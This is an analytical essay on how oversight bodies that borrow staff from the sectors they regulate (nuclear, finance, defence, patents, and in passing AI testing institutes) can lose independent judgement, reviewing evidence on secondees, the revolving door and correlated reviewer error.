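# Expertise capture: oversight bodies that depend on staff from the sectors they oversee

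## Oversight bodies, borrowed staff and the idea of expertise capture

Governments often staff the bodies that oversee a specialised sector with people from that sector. For *How Do We Watch the Watchers?*, Alves Pimenta (2023) interviewed an official in Brazil's defence ministry. The official described "civilians" there who wear suits and ties and hold civilian posts but are still called Colonel. The official said they have 30 years of military life behind them and react as military people.

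The same dependence exists in nuclear regulators that take staff from utilities and in tax authorities that take them from accountancy firms. A similar dependence exists in government institutes set up to test AI systems, where most of the industry experts used to work for AI companies. One worry is that such a body can no longer tell when the sector is wrong, but another is that it could never tell without these people.

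### What an oversight body has to judge

An oversight body is a public organisation with civilian authority to check or direct another organisation or a whole sector. Ministries, regulators, inspectorates and testing institutes all count. The authority comes from law, and a minister can hold it without technical knowledge of the sector. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, whose work Alves Pimenta reviews, described the relation between civilian leaders and generals as an "unequal dialogue" in which the civilians decide, regardless of who knows more. But civilian leaders still need advice on strategy, money and technical fact, and they have to judge that advice.

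Strategic claims are about whether the aims are right and the threats real, as when a navy tells its ministry that the next war will be fought at sea. Budget claims are about whether the navy's ships are worth the money. Technical claims are about whether something works and is safe, as when a utility says its reactor will stay cool through a power failure, or an AI company says its model will not help anyone build a weapon.

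An oversight body may be able to judge one kind of claim but not another, because strategic, budgetary and technical claims require different things of it. Strategy involves a large element of political choice, so an outsider is entitled to disagree, but a strategic claim can go untested for decades because the war it concerns may never come. An accountant can partly check a budget by comparing its estimates with the costs of similar projects, but not where an estimate rests on an engineer's opinion of what the project needs. A technical claim usually has a right answer, but finding it can take test facilities, design data and years of training.

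### Who supplies the expertise

Some of the people who make these judgments are career staff, who spend their working lives in the oversight body and do not depend on the overseen sector for their next job. The others differ in their ties to the sector and in what they can expect from it.

- A secondee comes from an employer in the sector for a fixed period and expects to go back. Whoever decides on the secondee's next promotion works for the organisation, or at least the sector, whose claims are on the desk.
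- A serving officer on posting keeps his or her place in the armed forces while working in a ministry. The posting is a stage in a military career, and the officer's later prospects lie mainly with superiors in uniform.
- A retired insider, rehired for a time as a civilian, has no promotion left to protect. What remains is outlook, friendship and sometimes the way into the job: according to the Brazilian official, a military manager can easily fill a post by contacting an old colleague in the reserve.
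- A former employee hired outright has resigned from the company and holds an ordinary contract. Nobody is keeping a job open. Going back is still possible, and regulators who came from industry and intend to return are one of the examples of "old" capture in the Center for Progressive Reform's *old and new capture*.
- A company employee who checks on the regulator's behalf never leaves the company at all. The name for this arrangement is delegation. The regulator keeps the legal authority and the company keeps the employee.

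"Borrowed staff" is a convenient term for secondees, serving officers and rehired retirees. It excludes former sector employees on ordinary contracts, who no longer have a formal tie to the sector, and delegation, where the regulator uses the sector's work without taking on its staff.

Staff can have career reasons to please a sector without sharing its outlook, or share its outlook without having anything much to gain from it. A young secondee who has spent two years in an accountancy firm may have picked up few of its habits of mind but still have much to gain from pleasing it. A retired colonel has little to gain but keeps the habits of a long military career. A rule about future jobs would therefore restrain the secondee but have no effect on the colonel.

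### Regulatory capture and its relatives

Regulatory capture is the usual name for the steering of a public body towards the interests of those it regulates and away from the public's. In the most famous version of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry, as a rule, obtains the regulation it lives under, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". On this account, firms buy favourable rules from officials, typically ones that keep competitors out.

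Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that accusations of capture had become too easy to make. They say anyone who claims capture should offer a falsifiable model of the public interest and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The claimant should also show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is proof on its own. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rules or completely replacing the policy and the agency.

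Their caution matters for the oldest example in the literature, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up in 1887 to regulate railway prices. According to Policy Exchange's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* (2013), the railways secured the appointment of a chairman who had learned the industry as a lawyer for railway clients, and the commission soon coordinated the railways' cartel. Writers on capture also often quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate attorney, advised a railway president to leave the commission alone because it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is a prediction by a potentially interested observer, not direct evidence that the prediction came true. The chairman's background does show how old the staffing problem is, since someone who understood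 railway rates in 1887 had quite probably learned about them from a railway.

Later writers dropped the assumption that officials must be acting for gain. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described information capture, in which an industry or other interest group gets the policy it wants by overwhelming agency staff with complex information. American agencies must consider every submission on a proposed rule, and Congress and the courts have failed to make anyone filter the submissions, so participants have an incentive to send too much information rather than too little.

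Cultural capture, the subject of Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), influences how regulators think and can occur without a bribe or the promise of a job. Engstrom (2013) calls it the "creeping colonization of ideas". ProMarket summarises the three mechanisms Kwak identified: regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people they consider higher in status, and people they have social relationships with.

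Capture can also occur when regulators hear plenty of contrary opinion. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the primary regulator of America's national banks, proposed two rules that would free those banks from more state law. Kwak recounts that the agency received more than 2,700 comment letters and that, excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the rules. The agency made some changes but kept the core of the rules. Kwak does not claim that this settles the matter, and he accepts that plausible arguments for financial deregulation existed at the time. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) admitted that the hard part of his paper was telling cultural capture from plain ideology. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it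 harmed the public and firms deliberately worked for it.

### A working definition of expertise capture

"Expertise capture" does not appear to have a settled definition. As a working definition, an oversight body suffers from it when it can judge a sector's claims only through people, knowledge or methods that the sector supplies. The closest idea in the older literature is Bagley's remark in *Agency Hygiene* (2010), quoted by Kwak, that an agency acting in good faith might depend on information from the firms it regulates and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically".

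Expertise capture can happen without anyone lying and without any change in policy. Suppose that a utility sends its regulator a calculation of how a reactor behaves when the power fails. The reviewers, who are secondees from other utilities, check the figures with software that the industry wrote, and they approve. If the calculation is correct, the public has lost nothing and the industry has gained nothing improper, so Carpenter and Moss would find no capture. But if the software had contained an error, the same reviewers would still have approved the result. The test is therefore whether the body could detect a wrong claim without the sector's help.

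The reverse is also possible. An inspector may know that a valve is unsafe but pass it in the hope of a job with the manufacturer. Better technical training would not prevent this, because the inspector already has the expertise to judge the valve.

An oversight body can depend on a sector for its methods as well as its staff. Before the financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed the major investment banks to calculate their net capital with their own internal models. In exchange, the SEC gained new oversight powers, which Kwak writes it left essentially unused. That looks bad whatever the reason, but it was expertise capture only if the SEC's staff could not have told a bad model from a good one had they used those powers.

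If read too literally, the test would apply to every overseer, because all overseers rely on the organisations they oversee for facts. An organisation knows more about its own conduct and technology than its overseer does, which is usually called information asymmetry. A legal power to demand documents reduces this asymmetry. Expertise capture is the problem that remains when the overseer has the documents but nobody independent can see what is wrong with them.

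Knowledge that someone acquired in the sector can also become independent of it. If an engineer has left a company for good and can spot a false claim without consulting her former colleagues, the oversight body that now employs her passes the test for that claim. It may stop passing as the technology changes and her knowledge becomes outdated. It may also fail if she learned the same mistaken assumption that the company still holds.

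A weakness of the definition is that nobody can observe a counterfactual directly. Carpenter and Moss's complaint about hasty diagnosis therefore applies here. A ministry full of colonels is a reason to suspect capture, but not proof of it. Better evidence comes from the sector's claims that later turned out to be false, if records show who noticed, when they noticed, and whether they had any obligation to the sector.

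### The case for borrowing

The simplest argument for borrowing staff is that nobody else may have the necessary expertise. *Beyond regulatory capture*, a paper on the protection of critical infrastructure, argues that regulating the risks of industries such as petroleum, civil aviation and nuclear power requires expertise that often exists only inside those industries. Even *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2021), which is about how the regulated co-opt and con their regulators, starts from the premise that rule-makers need industry's input to write sensible rules, and that some influence is therefore inevitable.

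An agency does not protect itself from capture by hiring officials who know little about the sector. When submissions arrive in the volume Wagner describes, an official who has never worked in the sector must either read everything or trust somebody's summary, but one who used to write such submissions has a fair idea which pages matter. On this reading, an agency that cannot review information sceptically may have hired too few insiders.

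Overseers can also make use of disagreements among insiders. Barry Posen's 1984 work on military doctrine, as Alves Pimenta summarises it, dealt with civilians who intervened to make armed forces innovate, often after a military failure. These civilians lacked expertise of their own and took their ideas from sources of military knowledge within the services.

Regulators would still be open to industry influence if they hired no insiders. Policy Exchange notes that all regulatory staff have to meet the industry often to get the information they need, and that people's views drift towards those of the people they meet. This drift may affect which issues the regulator looks at more than how it decides them, which makes it harder to spot. The economist John Kay, whom Policy Exchange quotes, thought that doing the job without this drift takes "both an abrasive personality and considerable intellectual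 curiosity". Some practitioners think that fear of contact with industry has itself done harm. *Regulatory capture* (Pink, 2023), written for regulators in Australia and New Zealand, endorses the view that they should understand the people they regulate and stop using the danger of capture as a reason not to engage with them.

The ways around this problem have their own difficulties. Agencies can turn to universities for research, but The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) lists this among the remedies that have drawbacks as well as benefits, and Carpenter and Moss's volume has a chapter on the capture of academics. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for the more drastic course of having no specialist rules and leaving new technology to the general law that courts already apply. The argument cites agencies' lack of expertise and their resulting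 need to seek guidance from industry experts. Under this approach the state would not have to staff a new regulator, but a judge deciding whether an AI system was defective would still want an expert witness, who may have learned the trade in the industry.

*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) states the trade-off more exactly in a formal model. In the model, an industry can spend resources to pull an official's preferences in its direction in two ways, one of which produces only influence while the other also produces information that reduces uncertainty about policy. The prospect of influence gives the industry a reason to produce that information. A minister therefore generally does better to appoint someone who is open to the informative kind of influence but starts out more opposed to the industry than the minister is, rather than someone who shares the minister's views exactly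 and can't be persuaded. Tai illustrates this with two SEC rulemakings, which show how the logic might work in practice but not how often it does. The model supports listening to the industry more strongly than it supports employing secondees, because secondees will probably start out friendlier to the industry than the minister.

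## How reliance on borrowed staff weakens a body's own judgement

An oversight body can lose its own judgement even if all its borrowed staff are honest and work hard for it. They leave after a few years and take most of what they learned about overseeing with them. If no career staff did the same work alongside them, nobody remains who knows how to do it. The usual account of how this gets worse over time is a cycle:

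1. The body cannot match industry pay, or has no specialist career to offer, so it borrows people.
2. The borrowed staff do the hardest technical work, because they can start at once.
3. Career staff get less practice at that work, and some of the best of them leave.
4. The body then struggles to frame questions, train newcomers or judge the work of the people it borrows.
5. It therefore borrows more.

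Scholars of public administration call a wider version of this "hollowing out". *The Thinning of Administrative Institutions in the Hollow State* argues that New Public Management, a set of government reforms, helped leave institutions too weak to administer well. In *Relying on consultancies like PwC undermines government capacity*, Helen Dickinson writes about Australia, where the public service spent almost A$21 billion on external labour in 2021–22. She accepts that some of this labour fills genuine gaps but thinks too much of it can undermine a government's long-term capability.

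The evidence for hollowing out is more limited than the idea's popularity suggests. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond hollowing out*, found that this evidence came from a small number of case studies and interviews. Nobody had systematically tested, across many public organisations, whether using consultants is associated with a loss of in-house managers.

### Where the cycle can break

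The cycle often starts with pay, as at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF funds research and is not a regulator, but scientists on loan from universities, called rotators, help it judge proposals from universities. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *National Science Foundation* (2018) that most rotators stay on their home institution's payroll, so the federal salary cap does not apply to them, and that NSF reimburses most of the cost. Between 2008 and 2017, rotators made up about 12% of NSF's workforce but 17% of its staff costs. NSF's inspector general calculated that the agency spent about $6.7 million more on rotators in 2012 than permanent employees would have cost.

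So NSF had the money for expensive scientists, but the pay cap limited what it could offer them as permanent employees. A body with more freedom over pay might never enter the cycle, though higher pay would not be enough at a body like Brazil's defence ministry, which has lacked a civilian career for people to join. The pay problem is severe for government AI institutes, because their recruits could earn far more at AI companies.

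Some bodies would borrow staff even if they could afford to hire their own. NSF says it uses rotators because they bring fresh perspectives and current knowledge of where science is going. Borrowing can also be cheaper than a consultancy contract. When the trade magazine Professional Pensions asked its readers about secondees from consultancies at Britain's Pensions Regulator, one reader quoted in its *Buzz* thought a secondment would be a "massive saving" compared with engaging the firm directly.

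Managers have good reason to give secondees difficult work immediately, because six months of training would use up a quarter of a two-year term. In The Pensions Regulator's *Secondment testimonials*, a former secondee recalls that the regulator expects people to "hit the ground running" and describes being given a caseload quickly. Career staff lose practice if managers give the calculations to secondees and the correspondence to everybody else, but managers can avoid dividing the work this way. According to GAO, rotators and permanent employees in similar positions at NSF generally do the same work.

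Career staff may also leave because borrowed staff hold many of the senior posts they could be promoted to. At NSF in October 2024, rotators held six of the eight posts at the head of directorates and 18 of the 36 at the head of divisions, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. Pay is another reason. The Niskanen Center's *You can't contract out the compass* argues that when governments outsource work at higher rates than they pay their own staff, the people they trained leave for the private sector.

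But governments can lose expertise without borrowing staff. Participants at a roundtable held by ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, took hollowing out seriously but said its causes were more complex than the use of consultants. *As government outsources more IT, highly skilled in-house technologists are more essential*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the US government dismissed 40 staff of the US Digital Service and the whole of 18F, another in-house technology team, within about a month. More than 20 others at the Digital Service resigned. A regulator that lost its engineers this way might then start borrowing staff, and a later observer could easily mistake the borrowing for the cause of the loss.

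The cycle also assumes that a body without its own experts uses outside experts badly. Some evidence for this comes from road building. The Niskanen Center cites a paper by Zachary Liscow of Yale on American state transport departments, in which one more employee per thousand residents is associated with a 26% lower cost per mile of highway. Understaffed departments hire consultants to manage projects, and the consultants often lack the continuity or incentive to do it well. The correlation may not be causal, because a well-run state might both staff its departments properly and build cheaply for other reasons.

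Kirkpatrick and colleagues carried out the best test of whether borrowing staff makes a body more dependent on borrowing. They studied 125 English public hospitals over six years and did not find that consultants replaced in-house managers and left hospitals with less management of their own. Hospitals with larger management functions used more consultants, which makes sense if managers hire them. But hospitals used fewer consultants if more of their managers did internal consulting, such as planning and running projects.

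The hospital evidence applies only indirectly to oversight bodies, because a consultant who advises a hospital is quite different from a secondee who checks a reactor. But the hospitals that used fewer outsiders were the ones with staff who could do the outsiders' particular job, which suggests that the total number of career staff is the wrong measure.

NSF's reliance on borrowed staff did not keep growing either. GAO found that the number and cost of its rotators stayed roughly stable relative to other staff for a decade. Career staff later took over all seven directorates that had a head. Each new head had already been a deputy there, and AIP reports that they had between five and more than twenty years at the agency. NSF had borrowed most of its leaders but kept career staff directly beneath them. Stable numbers do not prove that NSF's judgement stayed sound, though. GAO noted that NSF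 had never fully evaluated the results of using rotators, partly because they blend into the permanent workforce and are hard to assess separately.

### Counting the experience

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much experience a body can lose by relying on secondees. A regulator has 20 reviewers. Each year 10% of its career reviewers leave and it replaces them, so the average career reviewer has been there for about ten years. Secondees serve two-year terms with staggered starting dates, so the average secondee has been there for about one year.

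| Reviewers | Experience of overseeing (person-years) | Newcomers each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 career staff | 200 | 2 |
| 10 career staff, 10 secondees | 110 | 6 |
| 20 secondees | 20 | 10 |

Replacing half the career staff with borrowed staff removes almost half of the experience and triples the number of people who need to learn the job each year. The ten career reviewers, one of them new, have to train all the other newcomers on top of their own work.

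These figures assume that career staff leave at the same rate whatever the regulator does. If working beside better-paid secondees doubled that rate to 20% a year, their average service would fall to about five years, and the mixed regulator would have 60 person-years of experience rather than 110. Replacing some career staff with secondees accounts for the fall from 200 to 110, and the cycle accounts for the further fall to 60.

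The loss can also be hard to notice. Suppose the regulator with 20 career reviewers stops hiring career staff and fills every vacancy with a secondee. After seven years, slightly fewer than half of the original reviewers remain, but they have served 17 years on average, and the regulator still has about 170 person-years of experience. After fifteen years it has about 120, and roughly four people hold more than 100 of them. The regulator might look competent until those four retire.

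The table leaves out what secondees know when they arrive. If each brings eight years in the industry, a regulator with 20 secondees has 160 person-years of industry experience, while one with 20 career staff might have none. The table also gives a reviewer's tenth year the same weight as the first. If people learn nearly everything about overseeing in their first three years, the useful totals are about 52, 36 and 20, so a regulator with only career staff has less than three times the useful oversight experience of one with only secondees, instead of ten times.

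Still, each kind of experience can provide knowledge that the other lacks. Someone from a utility may know how engineers choose the inputs to a safety calculation, something a career reviewer might never learn inside the regulator. A career reviewer may remember that the same utility promised better data five years ago and never sent it.

Secondees take what they learn about oversight back to the sector when they leave. In *Learning by seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein (2019) found that academics returning from NSF helped their colleagues at home to generate ideas, frame proposals and understand NSF's processes. The researchers attributed the returnees' effect on colleagues to this transfer of knowledge, not to favours. The former secondee to The Pensions Regulator similarly reports gaining a much better understanding of the rules on pension funding and of trustees' different approaches.

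Better knowledge of the rules may help a firm both to follow them and to guess which parts of a submission the regulator will check. Either way, the sector learns more about its overseer with every secondment, while the overseer has to start again with the next secondee.

### Whether secondees keep their employer's outlook

Borrowed staff can weaken a body's judgement without being disloyal, though people who distrust secondment usually worry about disloyalty first. The best evidence on loyalty comes from the European Commission, the European Union's executive, which borrows "seconded national experts", mostly civil servants from the member states. Their home organisations keep paying their salaries and expect them back. If career incentives decide whose side people take, these officials should favour their own governments.

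*National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) describes the results of a web survey that researchers sent in early 2011 to all 1,098 national experts then at the Commission. About 400 replied. The researchers asked how far the experts felt they acted as representatives of the Commission and how far as representatives of their own government, then subtracted one score from the other. They did the same for the weight experts gave to each side's interests when putting forward a proposal.

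The experts leaned towards the Commission, and expecting to return home had only a weak effect. How they were treated at work seemed to matter more. Those who felt they were treated the same as permanent staff behaved more like Commission officials than those who felt like visitors.

*The Compound Machinery of Government*, an earlier study by Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, gives more detail about what people were loyal to. It combined three surveys, totalling 169 respondents, with 50 interviews. The table shows the percentage who described their loyalty as very or fairly strong. The researchers did not report an answer from the Nordic group about home ministries.

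| Loyalty towards | Current Nordic secondees | Current Dutch secondees | Former Dutch secondees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission as a whole | 69 | 70 | 42 |
| Their ministry at home | – | 73 | 77 |
| Their home country's state administration | 9 | 33 | 72 |
| Their own profession | 77 | 71 | 81 |

Secondees' loyalty seems to depend on where they currently work. Among current Dutch secondees to the Commission, 98% felt strongly loyal to their own unit there, but only a third felt strongly loyal to the Dutch administration. Among those who had gone home, 72% felt strongly loyal to the Dutch administration. The two groups were different people, so the comparison does not track changes in any individual's loyalty.

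But 73% of the secondees also felt strongly loyal to the ministry that had lent them, slightly more than felt that way about the Commission as a whole. Trondal and colleagues count this as loyalty to a department rather than a nation, which helps them conclude that national loyalties were fairly weak. That classification suits a study of whether governments control the Commission, but for an overseer that borrows staff from the organisations it oversees, loyalty to the lending employer is what matters.

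The interviews suggest that secondment did not cause more trouble partly because the secondees' employers mostly ignored them. "Out of sight, out of mind" was a common complaint. One Dutch official's boss visited the Commission department where the official worked and did not think to drop in. But Dutch and Scandinavian secondees believed that France made much more deliberate use of its secondees, and a Swedish government agency found that Britain's Cabinet Office coordinated its own closely. A company with a pending licence application would have a much stronger reason to keep in touch with its secondees than a Dutch ministry did.

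Secondees' conduct also varied. One former Dutch secondee said in an interview that they had examined papers from their home department especially critically and saved it from big blunders, but that colleagues there were not grateful. Another said that a head of unit at the Commission had used them to leak information to the Dutch side.

Borrowed staff may keep their home organisation's outlook more readily than they keep following its orders. Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, in *Representative bureaucracy*, found that secondees from countries that prefer national to European powers were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their home government. These officials did not need instructions to bring their country's view of the EU with them.

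All of these findings rest on what officials said about themselves. Trondal and colleagues acknowledge that people may underreport acting for their home country, and that those who volunteer for Brussels may already like the EU. The findings are also mostly about public servants lent by one public body to another. In a campaigner's article, *Conflicts of Interests in the EU*, Hoedeman (2008) points to 33 people, many of them from industry, who worked at the Commission while private firms paid them. A survey of mostly national civil servants provides little evidence about people in that position.

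### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Between 71% and 81% of the secondees in the earlier study felt strongly loyal to their profession. This is mostly reassuring, because an engineer who cares about engineering will resist pressure to approve bad work. However, the engineer learned what counts as bad work through the same training as the people who submitted it. Reviewers with the same training or assumptions tend to miss the same faults, which is called correlated error.

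Suppose that a company's own engineers miss a given fault with probability *p*, and that the overseer's reviewer also misses it with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². If their errors have correlation *r*, the probability that both miss it is

*p*² + *r·p*(1 − *p*).

The added term is the covariance of the two errors, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For two yes-or-no events that each have probability *p*, the covariance is *r* times *p*(1 − *p*).

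Suppose the company and its overseer each miss one fault in five (*p* = 0.2). If their errors are independent (*r* = 0), 4% of faults get past both. That share rises to 13.6% at *r* = 0.6 and to 20% at *r* = 1, which is as many as the company would miss with no overseer.

An overseer helps only by catching faults that the company has missed. At *r* = 0.6, a reviewer who misses 20% of all faults misses 68% of the faults the company missed. The reviewer therefore looks excellent on an ordinary test but is poor at catching the faults the public needs him to find.

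A less skilled outsider can therefore be more useful. Suppose an outside reviewer misses half of all faults, but his errors are independent of the company's. The company misses 20% of faults and the outsider misses half of those, so 10% get past both, compared with 13.6% when the reviewer is the skilled insider. With these numbers, the outsider does better than the insider as long as he misses fewer than 68% of faults.

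An insider is still the better reviewer if the subject is difficult enough. Suppose the fault lies deep in a simulation of a reactor's cooling system, and an outsider who cannot follow the simulation misses 80% of such faults. Then 16% get past both the company and the outsider, compared with 13.6% for the company and the insider, even though the insider shares the company's assumptions. An insider may also know where former colleagues cut corners and look there first. Her errors might then be negatively correlated with theirs, and at *r* = −0.1 only 2.4% of faults would get past both her and the company.

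An overseer may be able to use both insiders and outsiders. If the insider at *r* = 0.6 and the outsider who misses half of all faults both review the work, and the outsider's errors are independent of everyone else's, the share of faults that all three miss falls to 6.8%. This favours borrowing insiders while keeping people of a different background who are competent enough to argue with them.

The values of *r* here are illustrative, and in practice *r* would vary by kind of fault. It is probably low for an arithmetic slip and high for an assumption that everyone in the field learned at university. It also depends little on who employs the reviewer, since an engineer who has left a utility for good keeps the training she got there.

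Career staff can also share assumptions with the sector and with one another, and secondees may reduce this problem. Lampraki, Kolympiris and colleagues (2024) found that NSF's rotators (its secondees) chose to fund more novel research proposals than permanent employees, and influenced the permanent employees to do the same. According to Lab Manager's *Seconded Employees Provide More Novel and Innovative Ideas*, the researchers measured novelty by how similar a grant was to earlier grants in the same NSF programme, using data on rotators who served between 2000 and 2012, and also interviewed 37 people. This is evidence against the idea that career staff necessarily lose skill by working beside secondees, although choosing novel research is a different task from finding faults.

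The Institute for Government, a British think tank, cites a similar finding from an evaluation of a scheme that lent academics to government departments. Interviews suggested that the academics could challenge embedded ways of working. Both groups of secondees came from universities, and the British ones joined departments whose habits they did not share. A regulator that borrowed all its reviewers from the utilities it inspects would benefit much less, because the reviewers would bring with them the habits that most need challenging.

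## What happens when staff expect to return to industry: tax, finance and patents

The surveys of secondees at the European Commission recorded what officials said about their own loyalties. Economists have also compared what officials did in office with where they worked afterwards. Most of this research is about the "revolving door", the movement of people in either direction between a public body and the sector it oversees. It tests two rival predictions. One is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The other is that the prospect of an industry job makes them work harder or enforce more strictly, because firms pay more for people with visible skill.

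### How a future job could change an official's behaviour

The economist Che set out the main ideas in a formal model in 1995. As deHaan, Koh and colleagues describe it in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), an official in the model can use her time at an agency to build either technical expertise or connections with other officials, depending on what firms will later pay for. If a law firm wants someone who knows the rules well, she has a reason to learn them, which makes her a stricter enforcer. If the firm wants someone who can influence her old colleagues, she has a reason to befriend them and avoid upsetting potential employers. Salant suggested, also in 1995, that officials may enforce strictly to show prospective employers how competent they are.

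The same official may respond in both ways. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that in Che's model, tolerating some collusion may prompt officials to monitor harder. One reason may be that officials have to find a violation before they can trade leniency for anything.

De Chiara and Schwarz's model shows how a firm could buy leniency without making an explicit deal. A firm wants permission to produce something that is worth *G* to it. With probability *q* the product is unsafe and does damage *D* to other people, where *D* > *G* > *qD*. The government should therefore refuse permission if it knows the product is unsafe, but grant it if it doesn't know either way. It sends an official to look for evidence of danger. If he finds some and hides it, the firm gets permission.

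The firm would like to promise the official a well-paid job in return for leniency, but no court would enforce such a promise, and once the firm has its permission it has no immediate reason to keep it. It does have a long-term reason, because other officials can see whom it hires. If it hires lenient officials, their successors learn that leniency is rewarded. They wouldn't learn this from a bribe, because both sides have to keep it secret. The firm can also plausibly defend a job offer as recognition of the official's skill.

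A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows how much a firm could promise. Suppose that each year an official finds damaging evidence with probability *x*, and that the firm knows when he has hidden it. It then gives him a job that costs it *w* more than his work is worth. If it ever fails to do this, later officials report everything they find. The firm values money a year from now at *δ* times money today. It will keep rewarding officials as long as

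*w* ≤ *δx*(*G* − *w*)/(1 − *δ*).

The left side is the cost of rewarding this official, and the right side is the value of the leniency the firm can expect from his successors. The most the firm can credibly promise is therefore *δxG*/(1 − *δ* + *δx*), which is zero if it will never deal with the agency again. If *G* is £1 million and *x* is 0.1, a patient firm (*δ* = 0.95) can promise about £655,000, while an impatient one (*δ* = 0.5) can promise about £91,000.

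The government could pay officials a bonus for reporting evidence, but this becomes expensive when a patient firm can promise them so much. De Chiara and Schwarz usually favour a conditional ban, which lets officials join the firm only if they have reported evidence against it. They also find that the government may prefer officials who are less able to find evidence, because the firm gains less by capturing them, even though oversight bodies borrow staff for their ability.

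To tell the two predictions apart, researchers need data that link each decision to the official who made it, the firm it affected and the firm that later hired the official. If firms pay for skill, officials who later join industry should be stricter or more accurate in general. If firms reward favours, an official should be more lenient with a future employer than with other firms, especially when that employer is hiring, and the favourable decisions should turn out to be worse. It also helps if officials cannot choose their own cases, because an official who picked easy cases from a favourite firm would look lenient without lowering any standard.

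### Stricter officials and better jobs

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for an American banking regulator. They compared job moves between 1988 and 2013 with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a practice, that each federal agency took in each state and year. Slightly more officials left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, whereas fewer should have left if they were trading leniency for jobs. More people also joined the regulators at such times, and enforcement's association with arrivals was about six times as large as its association with departures.

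The data do not link individual officials to particular banks, so an examiner could go easy on one bank and then join it without affecting the statewide totals. Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve". Their preferred explanation, which they call regulatory schooling, also raises a concern, because if officials earn more in industry for understanding complicated rules, they have a reason to favour such rules.

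The same CVs support part of the cycle described in the previous section, whatever the officials' motives were. Officials with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others, a large difference given a median stay of six years. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started two decades later. Departures rose when the economy was doing well, so banking regulators had the most trouble keeping well-qualified people when banks could best afford to hire them.

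Researchers can more easily connect SEC lawyers to their work because court dockets name the lawyers on each case. DeHaan and colleagues followed 336 of these lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% of the lawyers still worked for the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers measured strictness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

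Lawyers who left for law firms had obtained larger damages than their colleagues in cases where there were any, but did not differ from them on the other two measures. The differences were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC, even though these firms had the most to gain from a lenient prosecutor. Moving from the middle of the researchers' scale of specialisation to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charging the chief executive.

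On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when a lawyer who later joined a specialist firm had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when the firm already employed many former SEC staff. Connections might matter more in both situations, as Che's model would predict.

The study covers only what happened after the SEC had filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation to please a future employer. The SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge. Better lawyers may also win more and receive better job offers, in which case the prospect of a job did not make anyone stricter. DeHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability, partly by recording who had attended an Ivy League law school, but this is a rough measure. Hayes (2015) examined how the study measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight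 in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*. Cox and Thomas (2019) later described the research on whether the revolving door weakens the SEC as inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*.

Another approach is to study the firms that hire former officials. Shive and Forster (2017) did this in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, with data on American financial firms between 2001 and 2015. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, their sample was 994 listed firms, 31% of which had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry.

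Shive and Forster found that in the quarter after a firm hired a former employee of its regulator, its firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and its borrowing fell too. They did not find this pattern when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it. They also found little sign of the favours investors might have expected, such as weaker enforcement or lower fines, in the two years on either side of a hire. They could only see public enforcement, though, and conclude that any trading of favours was not flagrant. The hire may not have caused the fall in risk, because a firm that has already decided to take fewer risks might hire a former regulator to help.

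### Patent examiners and their future employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) uses data that could reveal favours to a particular firm. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file the applications. After two years at the office, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. Supervisors must review examiners' decisions but mostly approve them without much scrutiny. The cover sheet of each decision letter names both the examiner and the law firm, so the firm knows who decided.

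The office allocates applications more or less at random among the examiners in each technical specialism, so examiners can't easily favour a firm by choosing its best applications. The researchers linked just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. They could then compare how the same examiner treated different firms, while allowing for some firms doing better with every examiner.

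Patent examiners who later joined law firms granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. They also granted patents more readily to other firms in their future employer's postal district that might equally have hired them. The effect was larger in years when private firms were hiring heavily.

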